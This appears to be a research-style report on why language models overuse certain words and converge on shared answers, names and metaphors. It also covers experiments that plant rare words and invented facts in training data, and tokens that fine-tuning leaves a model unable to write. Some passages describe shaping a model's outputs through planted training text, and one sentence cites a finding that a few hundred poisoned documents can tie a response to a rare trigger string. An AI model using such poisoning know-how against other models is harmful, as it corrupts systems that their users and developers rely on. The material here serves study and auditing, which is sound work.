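When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward think "nuanced" may have stood out as "delve" had, though they noticed this only after seeing the data.

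Even a real preference of 52.4% looks too small to change a model's vocabulary, but preference training can amplify it. Llama 3 models learn preferences through direct preference optimisation. In its ideal form, this method multiplies the odds of the model writing one answer instead of another by

(odds that raters prefer it)^(1/β)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 are about 1.10. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the factor is about 2.6. Four rounds of training, each with fresh ratings that show the same preference, would produce a factor of about 46. "Underscore" became 29 times as common between Base and Instruct, so a slight preference could be enough if training repeated it or used a small β. The calculation applies to whole answers, however, and the experiment did not measure how much of the preference was due to any single word.

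### The claim about African annotators

In 2024, the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that a stranger had sent him an email containing "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported that many Nigerians objected. Around the same time, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in a Guardian column that ChatGPT had learned the word from workers in countries such as Nigeria, where it is more common in formal English and where AI companies hire people to rate answers. The essay *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) says that some people came to accept Nigerian English as the explanation, but describes the model picking up regional usage from web text instead.

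For the claim to be true, Nigerians would have to use "delve" more than other people do, and their usage would have to reach the model.

Juzek and Ward checked the first part of the claim against the International Corpus of English, which has collections of about a million words for many national varieties. They found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any variety. But a word that people use less than once per million words may not appear at all in a collection that size, so this is weak evidence against the claim.

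Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found some support for it. Chooi counted pairs of adjacent words that include "delve" or a form such as "delves", and found five among about 400,000 pairs in written Nigerian English and 22 among seven million in American English. The Nigerian rate is about four times as high. This difference is based on very few uses of the word, since each use in running text normally belongs to two pairs. The collections also cover different kinds of writing.

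A fourfold difference would also be far too small to explain the overuse by imitation alone. The Nigerian rate is about 12 per million, while GPT-3.5 used "delve", "delves" and "delved" about 209 times per million in its abstracts. The raters' dialect could at most have given them a slight preference for the word, which training then amplified.

Chooi's study is also the only direct test of the second part. In March 2024, workers in Nigeria lost access to Remotasks, a platform that the company Scale AI used to supply ratings to AI developers. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Meta used Scale's workers, which Chooi considers highly likely, Nigerians could have rated answers for Llama 2 but probably not for Llama 3.1.

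Chooi generated text with the base and chat versions of both models, and measured how far the frequencies of its word pairs were from those of Nigerian and American English. The distance runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap:

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
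| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference between the two distances grew in Llama 2 and shrank in Llama 3.1, as the hypothesis predicts, but the changes are tiny. Both chat models are further from both varieties than their base models are. Llama 2 moved less far from Nigerian English than from the other variety, rather than towards it as Chooi says. A clearer finding is that the Llama 2 chat model avoids contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English does. Other changes in Meta's training during that year could have caused this too.

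Chooi concludes that the test's counts for "delve" are too small to settle the matter. The count rose from one word pair in the Llama 2 base model's text to seven in the chat model's, and from two to twelve for Llama 3.1. The first increase is slightly larger proportionally, but Llama 3.1 ended up with the higher rate, about 49 per million compared with 31. That higher rate fits the hypothesis poorly, since the Nigerian raters had supposedly gone by then, though Llama 3.1 could have picked up the word from text that other models wrote.

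The experiment with mostly African raters doesn't settle the question either, because it excluded every version with "delve" and had no comparison group from the United States or Britain. Juzek and Ward suggest that the task itself may be responsible, because people who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may treat certain words as a mark of quality. Young raters may also have favoured words that were already becoming more common, as almost all of the 21 words were before ChatGPT. No published experiment has compared these explanations.

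### What newer models do

The list of overused words began to change soon after the first studies. In an appendix, Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024:

| Word | PubMed abstracts, per million words | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
| delve | 1.0 | 19 | 18 |
| boasts | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
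| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |
| underscore | 7.9 | 18 | 1,365 |

The frequency of "delves" fell by almost seven eighths, while "underscore" became 75 times as common. Raters who had come to dislike "delve" could have caused its decline, or OpenAI could have acted against the word directly. In the new test, the model was also told that it was a world-leading scientist, but a spot check of GPT-4o with a plainer instruction gave similar results.

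Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found that almost all of the 379 style words from the earlier study were still more common than expected in abstracts from 2025. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. They combined many such words to estimate that 89% of full papers that month showed signs of help from a model.

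The estimate extends trends from 2018 to 2022 by three years, during which people may have started to copy or avoid the style of language models. It also measures word use in papers, whose authors use many different models and edit the output, so a persistent excess of "intricate" in 2025 does not show that the newest model of that year overused it.

There is little evidence for models released in 2026. Roongta and colleagues found that the typical model did not overuse "delve", but they did not test scientific abstracts. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed models from eight developers up to October 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. The user complaints they collected are mostly about other habits, such as dense wording in GPT-6 Astra and coined expressions in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Juzek and Ward have published their prompts and code, so anyone with access to a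 current model could repeat the original test.

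## The same one-word answers from 105 models

Meta's Llama overuses many of the words that made ChatGPT's style notorious, although different companies trained them. To see how far this overlap extends, Parikh (2026) asked models from more than twenty developers for single words and compared the answers in *The One-Word Census*. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts, and the October version covers 105 models and 96 prompts.

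### How the census measures agreement

Ninety-five of the 96 prompts name a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other is "Pick a word", also limited to one word. Parikh sent nearly every model each prompt eight times, always in a new conversation without a system prompt.

The score of an answer depends on how often the other models gave it:

s(a) = −log₂ [(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

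Here count(a) is the number of times other models gave answer a, N is the number of answers they gave in that category, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. The score, called surprisal, is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as common. Suppose the other models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", with 20 different trees among them, and 790 of the answers were "oak". "Oak" would score about 0.1 bits, and a tree that no other model named would score about 9.7 bits.

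A model's overall score is the average score of its answers, and ranges from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. A typical answer from Phi-4 is about a twentieth as common among the other models as a typical answer from Opus. Part of the gap comes from random sampling. When Parikh requested the most likely token every time, Phi-4's score fell to 3.32 but was still the highest. Many services, including those for every Claude model, did not apply this setting.

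Counting exact words avoids a weakness in an earlier study of convergence, which treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that express different ideas also score above 0.8, because they respond to the same prompt.

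### The favourite words

"Oak" and "hammer" each made up 95% of the answers in their categories, and "rose" and "carrot" each made up 92%. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80%. Agreement was weakest on virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23%. The prompt "Pick a word" allowed any English word, yet 372 of 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity". "Apple" was second with 44 answers, and "ephemeral" was third with 30.

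Even models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time.

The favourites aren't simply the most frequent words in English. Asked to "Pick a word", the models gave 122 different words, and "serendipity" ranks only 113th among them in general frequency. If models chose among the answers in each category in proportion to general frequency, their favourite would average 12% of the answers, but it actually averaged 63%.

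People also have favourite answers, but weaker ones. Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with a survey in which American students listed examples of each, and counted only each student's first answer. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The size of the gap is approximate, because the students are a narrow group from around 2004 and writing a list is a different task from giving one word.

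### What each stage of training adds

Parikh also gave the 96 prompts to open models at successive stages of training, with 20 samples per prompt, and scored them against the 105 models. Tülu 3 is an open project that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The percentages show how many answers matched the panel's commonest one:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
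|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 bits, 23% | 2.44 bits, 54% | 2.18 bits, 58% | 2.15 bits, 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 bits, 25% | 3.74 bits, 37% | 3.36 bits, 43% | 3.26 bits, 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 bits, 5% | 5.62 bits, 22% | 5.75 bits, 19% | 5.92 bits, 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest change in all three models. After it, Olmo 3.1 32B's average answer was about eleven times as common among the panel's answers as before. Preference training and reinforcement learning added little, and in Tülu 3 they moved the model's answers slightly away from the panel's.

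A base model, however, may continue "Name a tree" with another instruction or part of a worksheet, so some of the drop in surprisal could come from the model learning to answer at all. To check this, Parikh took the panel's top answers in each category, about six on average, and measured the probability that each model assigned to them, without sampling any answers.

The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still raised the favourite's share of the probability among the candidates from 0.44 to 0.58, a factor of 1.3. Its share of sampled answers grew by a factor of 2.3, so much of that increase must have come at the expense of text outside the candidate list. The check can't show how much of that text was failed answers and how much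 was valid but unusual ones, such as a rare tree.

"Serendipity", by contrast, became more common and then less common during the training of Olmo 3.1 32B. The model was asked to pick a word about 200 times at each stage. The base model never chose "serendipity", but after fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%. Its share fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning. That final 2% is about four answers, too few to show a lasting increase over the base model. The two smaller models never gave the word in 50 attempts at any stage. Olmo's training shows how the habit can arise, but does not explain why it is so strong in commercial models.

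### Elara, Elias and Elena Vasquez

Fictional names show convergence in longer texts. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models write 5,000 stories each from prompts such as "Write a story". "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The rates per million words reveal large differences between models:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 7B | Recent novels |
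|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

Three of the models each have their own favourite name, which Claude rarely uses. But all four models write about lighthouses hundreds of times as often as novelists do.

Pooled figures can exaggerate how widely models share a name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that 18.0% of named characters in English stories from 19 models are called "Elara". Six of those models are versions of Qwen, and they account for about two thirds of the Elaras in a list of each model's two most common English names.

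In the same study, each model was told not to use its 20 most frequent names. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from about 7% to 1.6%, but the models then concentrated on other names. Google's Gemma, for example, replaced "Tiber" with "Hemlock". Many of the replacements were invented, and the proportion of characters in English stories whose first name appears in the US register of given names fell from 52% to 20%.

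*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that requests for a fictional expert produce full names specific to each company's models. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of 30 responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in up to 93%. GPT models favoured "Elara Voss", using it in up to 23%. The names also change between versions, with "Elena Vasquez" falling to 6% in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

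According to the newsletter Read Max, no character in any book published before 2023 was called Elara Voss. Models can't have learned the full name from older novels, but they could have combined a first name and a surname learned separately.

### Why models from different companies agree

One possible reason is that companies pretrain on much of the same text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked base models from Meta (Llama), the Allen Institute (Olmo) and Alibaba (Qwen) to complete metaphors, starting each prompt with "Sure! Happy to help." All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. But 87% of Llama's metaphors for time compared it to a river, while 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen's compared it to a thief.

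Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. This brought out clear favourites for most of the topics they tested. They then added one more metaphor per topic to the examples. When the added metaphor was already the model's favourite, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it compared the topic to an implausible food, such as time to a sandwich, the model didn't pick it up at all. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies, so fine-tuning can introduce a new favourite if the examples repeat it enough.

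Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found similar evidence in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They asked models for random numbers and dice rolls, using 100 different openings for the answer. In the base models, the distribution of numbers varied with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly every opening gave the same distribution, close to one that the base model had already produced with one of the openings. A distribution from Olmo 2's base model also predicted Tülu 3's answers, though some resemblance was to be expected because they chose it from 100 candidates as the closest to those answers.

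Nor does agreement between recent base models prove that the favourites come from human writing, because newer web crawls already contain machine-written text.

Models can also acquire favourites directly from each other. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3's reasoning version came from Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1, and that some of those for its ordinary chat version came from OpenAI's GPT models. Brzozowski and Chung report that a name spread this way. Claude Sonnet had written training text on five unrelated subjects, and its default character at the time, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in the output of models trained on that text.

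"Serendipity" may have reached Olmo by this route. Parikh found it in 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, or about one in 5,400. Some of these examples contain a simulated tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often (21 times). No one has yet trained a copy of the model without these examples to see whether the word disappears.

The third possibility is that companies tune their models in similar ways, for example with raters who favour the same words. Parikh's comparison of two DeepSeek models shows how much tuning matters. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 scores 1.61 bits and V3.2 scores 3.23. Most of the difference comes from how widely the models sample. When each model always picks its top-scoring token, the gap shrinks, with scores of 1.48 and 2.03.

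These explanations probably apply to different words. Shared text is the most likely source of oaks, bridges and shadows, which base models already favour. It explains "Elena Vasquez" poorly, since other companies' models must have been trained on much of the same web text but don't favour the name. Copying between models fits the timing of "serendipity" in Olmo, but the evidence is only a correlation.

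### From one word to running prose

The models still largely agreed without the one-word limit. When Parikh took the first answer in each free reply, "oak" still led with 95%. Famous people were an exception, with the leading painter changing from Picasso in one-word answers to Vincent van Gogh in free replies. The ranking of models also changed a good deal (rank correlation 0.58), so a model's score is less reliable than the list of favourites.

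Even when a model can reply freely to "Name a tree", it is still being asked for an example. In an essay or a letter, the subject and the preceding words usually determine which tree to mention, if any. "Write a story" leaves the name and setting as open as "Pick a word" leaves the word, which may be why the same lighthouses keep appearing in models' stories.

More context in the prompt can make a model repeat its favourite words less often. The study of character names gave models five objects to include in a story, either as a list of words or as pictures. The chance that two characters in stories by Qwen 3.5 shared a name was 13.5% with the word list and 1.4% with pictures. The effect was inconsistent, though, and Gemma repeated names just as often with pictures as with words.

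Responses can also share ideas without sharing vocabulary. Karouzos and colleagues compared 16 responses by the same model to each of a set of fiction prompts. Between the base model and the finished reasoning version of Olmo 3, the average distance in meaning between responses fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of how varied the wording was rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

The census therefore measures which words a model chooses when almost nothing constrains the choice. It can't provide an overrepresentation ratio for prose, because a model could answer "serendipity" every time someone asks for a word and still use it in essays only as often as people do.

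## The word "vermilion" and other words planted in training text

"Serendipity" may have reached Olmo through a few hundred fine-tuning examples, but nobody has checked by training the model without them. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, instead planted a word in a model's training text and measured how the model's answers changed. One of their texts included the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water.

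### Why a rare word gives a clean signal

Common words work poorly in this kind of experiment because the rest of the training text is full of them. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning runs used 160 examples, 20 of which were copies of the planted text. If the other 140 averaged 100 tokens each, they would contain "the" about 700 times. A word that people use 0.5 times per million tokens would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in them. If that word becomes much more likely, the planted text is almost certainly the reason. The main alternative explanation is a side effect of updates on other words, which a second run without the planted text can rule out.

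Even a word as rare as "vermilion" appears too often in ordinary pretraining text for a model's use of it to be traced to planted examples. A batch of four million tokens would contain it about twice, and 100 batches would contain it about 200 times. Researchers who experiment on pretraining therefore plant invented names or random strings instead.

Privacy researchers call such a string a canary, and use it to test whether a model memorises details from its training text. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a score for this, called exposure. The researchers pick a secret at random from a set R of possible secrets, plant it, and rank all the possible secrets by how probable the trained model finds them:

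exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank of the planted secret)

A six-digit code has a million possible values. The planted code's exposure is 19.9 bits if it ranks first among them and 10 bits if it ranks 1,000th. At the lower rank, the model would hardly ever write the code, but a code it had never encountered would rank that high only once in 1,000 tries. Exposure can therefore show that a model has learned something from a string long before the string appears in its output. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the score for this purpose in fine-tuning experiments.

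Experiments with canaries also suggest that rare tokens give the clearest signal. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) made canaries by adding a single token to each of 1,000 ordinary texts, and in one version they chose the least common tokens in the data. They then used the model's probabilities to try to tell which canaries it had trained on. With a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unused canaries, they identified 49.6% of the planted ones in a small Qwen model, compared with 4.2% for the earlier, random kind. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found the same advantage for rare tokens when they planted canaries during pretraining.

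A canary made of rare tokens has the drawback of being unlike normal text. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off in which unusual canaries are the easiest to identify, but more natural ones are better evidence about real data. "Vermilion" is a compromise because it is an uncommon but real word that fits into ordinary sentences.

### How the "vermilion" experiments worked

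Sun and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generate most of their dataset, which they call Outlandish. It has 1,320 short texts built around 12 keywords, with 110 texts for each:

- colours: mauve, vermilion, purple
- places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
- jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher
- foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Each keyword has 11 categories of texts, with ten texts in each category. The categories include true statements, dull stories, exaggerations, falsehoods, and stories with their words in random order. Because many different texts lead up to the same word, the researchers could compare the effects of the contexts.

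Each training run used one text, which replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The other examples came either from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, or from Wikipedia. The models were Gemma 2B, Llama 7B, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, and an instruction-tuned relative of PaLM 2 called FLAN. Covering the whole dataset with ten combinations of model and training method took 13,200 separate runs.

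After each run, the researchers gave the model the beginnings of unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". They measured how much more probable the keyword had become as the next word. The average increase is the priming score, named after an effect in psychology in which one experience influences the response to the next:

S_prime = average over prompts T of [P_after(keyword | T) / P_before(keyword | T)]

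A second score, for memorisation, is the same ratio for the planted text's own context.

The priming score resembles an overrepresentation ratio, but it averages the ratios from individual prompts, which gives great weight to prompts where the word was extremely unlikely before training. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.00001 to 0.001 in a prompt about sand and from 0.01 to 0.02 in one about a sunset. The two ratios are 100 and 2, so the priming score is 51. But the total probability across the two prompts rises only from 0.010 to 0.021, so a reader of the model's answers would see the word about twice as often.

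Sun and colleagues checked that priming affects what the model writes by sampling the next ten tokens after each prompt. The keyword appeared more often when the priming score was higher. One answer described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". In some cases, the keyword replaced an answer to which the model had previously assigned a high probability.

### Improbable words spread the most

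The researchers tested whether eight properties of the texts, measured before training, could predict priming. These included the text's length, its readability and how well the model predicted it overall. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in the planted text. The less probable the keyword was, the more it spread after training.

There also seems to be a threshold at a probability of about one in 1,000. Keywords below it caused priming, while those above it caused very little. Both findings held across all three model families, both sizes of PaLM 2, and fine-tuning as well as continued pretraining.

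The formula can't fully explain the relationship. Dividing by a small starting probability does give a large ratio, but the starting probability in the formula comes from the test prompts, which are the same for all 110 texts with a given keyword. The predictor is the keyword's probability in the planted text, which varies from text to text. The relationship also appears even among texts that share a keyword.

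The threshold applies to how improbable a word is in its context, not how rare it is in English. "Teacher" and "Canada" are common words, but either can be improbable in a strange enough story. The same may be true of "wait" in the middle of an equation.

A plausible explanation is that the model has to change more to learn a surprising word. If the other words' scores stay the same, raising a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 takes an increase of 2.2 points in its score, while raising it from 0.00001 to 0.5 takes 11.5. The larger change could well spill over into other contexts. To test this, Sun and colleagues tracked memorisation and priming over the first five updates. In PaLM 2, texts whose memorisation rose more also caused more priming, as the explanation predicts. In Llama and Gemma, the two changes were not linked in this way, and the researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

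The effect was much weaker outside the keyword's theme. A model trained on the joy text became far more likely to write "vermilion" where a sentence called for a colour, but only slightly more likely to do so where it called for a country or a job. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in the errors models make after learning new facts. Performance fell by 25.6% on tasks whose wording matched the training text, but by only 5.9% on tasks with a token overlap of 0.52.

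### Three presentations were enough

Replacing one example in eight for 20 batches in a row is a lot of exposure, so the researchers also spaced the planted text out, to as little as once every 50 batches. The link between surprise and priming remained. In a test that used 440 texts with four of the keywords, the link was already clear after three presentations spaced 20 batches apart.

This seems to conflict with Fortier and colleagues' sandwich metaphor, which their model learned only from several copies. But the two studies set very different standards. Fortier and colleagues counted the answers their model gave, whereas a priming score can rise tenfold while the word is still too unlikely to appear in a hundred answers.

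The small batches also gave each presentation more influence on the model. Even when the planted text appeared only once every 20 batches, it was one example in 160. In pretraining, a batch typically contains thousands of passages, and a rare text may not appear again for a very long time.

### Two ways to limit the spread

If low probability causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite the texts to lead up to the keyword gradually. For example, Gemini rewrote a false claim that ripe bananas are vermilion so that the phrase "a bright red-orange color" came before the keyword. The researchers call these additions stepping stones.

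The second method changes the training instead of the text. After the last batch, Sun and colleagues compared the model's parameters with their values before training and undid the largest 8% of the changes. They found this method by accident. Developers who simplify an update usually keep only its largest changes. When the researchers did this, both memorisation and priming survived, but when they kept a slice of smaller changes instead, priming fell.

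| Median reduction in priming | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 75% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Undoing the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

In both cases, the models still memorised the planted text. Undoing the largest changes also did not worsen PaLM 2's predictions of Wikipedia text, but undoing only 4% of them had little effect on priming.

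The researchers tested stepping stones on the texts that had caused the most priming. They report using 48 texts, four for each keyword, although according to an appendix the experiment covered only four keywords. Testing only the worst cases can make a remedy look more effective than it is, since some of their high scores may be due to chance. But plain rewording reduced priming less than stepping stones did, which suggests that leading up to the keyword gradually matters. Neither method removes the effect, since a priming score of 1,000 would still be 250 after a 75% reduction.

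A developer would also need to know which texts to rewrite. The probability threshold could help, because a program can search new training data for words to which the current model assigns a very low probability. Undoing the largest changes requires no such search, but Sun and colleagues tried it only after runs of about 20 batches. After a long run, the largest changes may include much of what the developer wanted the model to learn.

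### Invented facts in pretraining

For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues tested how long the effect of planted text lasts. They resumed pretraining the first Olmo models from saved checkpoints and added 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Each passage took up part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048 sequences, or about four million tokens. Some passages appeared only once, and others appeared ten times, 100 batches apart, either word for word or as paraphrases.

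The researchers then measured the log-probability of short phrases that complete sentences about these facts, such as "Zorgon's leadership". The log-probability jumped after every exposure, peaked within about 50 batches, and then declined until the next exposure. The model usually kept some of each gain until then, so the gains accumulated.

Chang and colleagues describe the forgetting with the share of the gain that remains, R. If t is the number of batches since the peak after the last exposure, then R falls by about the same amount each time t grows tenfold:

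R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, *a* was 0.25 for passages repeated word for word. Between the 10th and the 1,000th batch, the model therefore lost about half of its gain. For paraphrased passages, *a* was 0.21. Exact repetition produced larger jumps but faster forgetting, and the two kinds of passage ended up at about the same level.

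Extending the line to R = 0 gives an estimate that the whole gain would be gone after about 105 billion tokens for the repeated passages. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn a fact that appears less than once in that many tokens, however long the training lasts. The figure is a considerable extrapolation, because 105 billion tokens is about 25,000 batches and they followed the forgetting for only about 1,500. They also warn that the limit probably differs between kinds of knowledge.

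Taken at face value, the limit is very low for words. A word at that limit would appear about 56 times in Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. A word that people use 0.5 times per million tokens would appear in almost every batch, so forgetting between exposures would hardly keep the model from learning it.

Batch size also matters. When Chang and colleagues reduced it from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure caused a larger jump, but the point of complete forgetting came dozens of times sooner. The batches of eight in the "vermilion" experiments may therefore have made priming look stronger, and perhaps more short-lived, than it would be in pretraining. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, an earlier paper that used the Outlandish texts, found that models retained, for tens of thousands of training steps, planted claims that contradict common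 knowledge. This does not show that the keywords also kept turning up elsewhere.

### Later experiments on whole training runs

Chang and colleagues added their passages to models that were already partly trained. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 from scratch on 210 billion tokens, and ran ten experiments at once. For one experiment, they used another model to paraphrase four of Chang and colleagues' invented texts 10,000 times each. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured how well the model had learned the facts in these texts, then added more or fewer paraphrases so that the model kept learning them at a steady pace.

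By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about the invented facts correctly. This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text, which is 0.003% of the training data. That is far more than three presentations of a short story, but the model had to give the right answer, not just assign a word a somewhat higher probability. The steady pace probably also increased the number of tokens needed, since the model would have forgotten much of what it learned early on.

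The best evidence on timing comes from *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair learned from ordinary web text, and the other from the same text with book passages, invented biographies and test questions added. They chose at random how many times each item appeared: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. The items with zero copies show how well a model can guess text it hasn't read, so any difference in memory must come from the copies.

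The finished model did not retain additions that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Models trained on 500 billion tokens also retained less from the same number of copies than models trained on 100 billion. Dilution does not weaken every planted association, however. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a few hundred documents can tie a response to a rare string whatever the model's size.

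The timing result suggests that overused words most likely come from text used late in training. A batch of odd stories early in pretraining would probably leave little trace unless later text repeated the same words. The same stories would probably have more effect in the fine-tuning data, because they would come last and make up a much larger share of the text.

Outsiders can also study planted text in a larger public project. The developers of the open model Apertus put passages from old books into its pretraining data between 1 and 128 times, according to *Apertus* (2025), and released the passages.

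Even with careful planting, a model's output may not reliably show which text it learned from. In another of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared in that form in its training text. A model can evidently piece together a passage from other text. This is less of a problem for single rare words than for long passages, but a search for exact matches could still miss a source that uses a different spelling or a related form of the word.

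### From a planted word to an overused one

Most of these experiments measure memorization, and a model can memorize a string without generating it. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) compared detecting canaries from a model's probabilities with detecting them from text the model had generated. A canary had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the generated text. Canaries made of rare, unlikely sequences were the easiest to detect from the probabilities but worked less well in generated text, so a strong signal in the probabilities is a poor guide to what users will read.

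Sun and colleagues come closest to measuring overuse, because they tested the keyword in unrelated sentences. Their results show that a handful of odd texts can make a model use a word where it doesn't belong. But the models were small or are now several years old, and each run was short. The researchers did not report whether "vermilion" was still spreading after thousands of further batches of ordinary text.

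The experiments are a poor match for "marinade". "Vermilion" spread mainly to places where a colour would fit, but o3 and GPT-5 wrote "marinade" in notes that had nothing to do with food. o3's odd words also became common during reinforcement learning, when the model was training on its own text. Training on a successful rollout that contains a stray word still resembles training on a planted text, because both raise the probability of a word that was unlikely in its context. Sun and colleagues did not test whether such a word then spreads to other contexts, as "vermilion" did.

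"Serendipity" is a better match. The word is much rarer in Olmo's fine-tuning examples than the planted texts were in Sun and colleagues' runs, where one example in 400 was planted even at the widest spacing. But Olmo had hundreds of examples containing the word, and those with the simulated random-word tool provide nearly the same context as the prompt "Pick a word", so the model would not have had to generalize far.

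## Words a model cannot say: untrained and forgotten tokens

Fine-tuning can make a model overuse a word, but it can also leave the model unable to write a word that rarely appears in the training examples. In 2026, users noticed that the M2 models from the Chinese company MiniMax could not write the name of the singer Ma Jiaqi, although the models could answer questions about his band and debut.

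### How MiniMax's model lost a name

The M2 vocabulary has one token for the surname Ma and another for the whole given name, Jiaqi. MiniMax first suspected that pretraining had split "Jiaqi" into its two characters, and that the model had therefore never learned the combined token used in later stages.

Three checks of the base model ruled this out. The first two concerned the token's input vector, the list of numbers that represents the token when the model reads it. Untrained tokens tend to have unusually short vectors, but the one for "Jiaqi" had a normal length. The vectors closest to it belonged mostly to the names of other Chinese celebrities, so the model had learned what kind of word it was. For the third check, MiniMax gave the model a few questions and answers about other bands, then asked who led Ma Jiaqi's band. The base model wrote his name, but the finished model did not.

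The loss therefore happened after pretraining. MiniMax searched the data for the later stages and found fewer than five examples that contained the token.

To explain why the model could still understand the name, MiniMax compared its parameters before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Besides its input vector, each token has an output vector, which determines the token's score:

z_w = h · u_w

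Here h is the model's internal state at that point in the text and u_w is the output vector of token w. The input vectors had barely changed, but the output vector for "Jiaqi" had changed more than almost any other. Its neighbours were mainly names in the base model, but after SFT they included scraps of encoded data and markers for calling software tools.

The failure also depended on the prompt. In MiniMax's tests, a model with standard SFT wrote the name correctly when the request contained it, and failed only when it had to supply the name itself. With some other words, the model failed even to copy them. When asked to repeat the Chinese word for "local tax" three times, the model wrote a word for "advantage" that starts with the same character.

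### Why neglect changes a token's score

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as in reinforcement learning, many tiny decreases in a rare word's score normally offset a few large increases. If the word never appears in the SFT data, it gets only the decreases.

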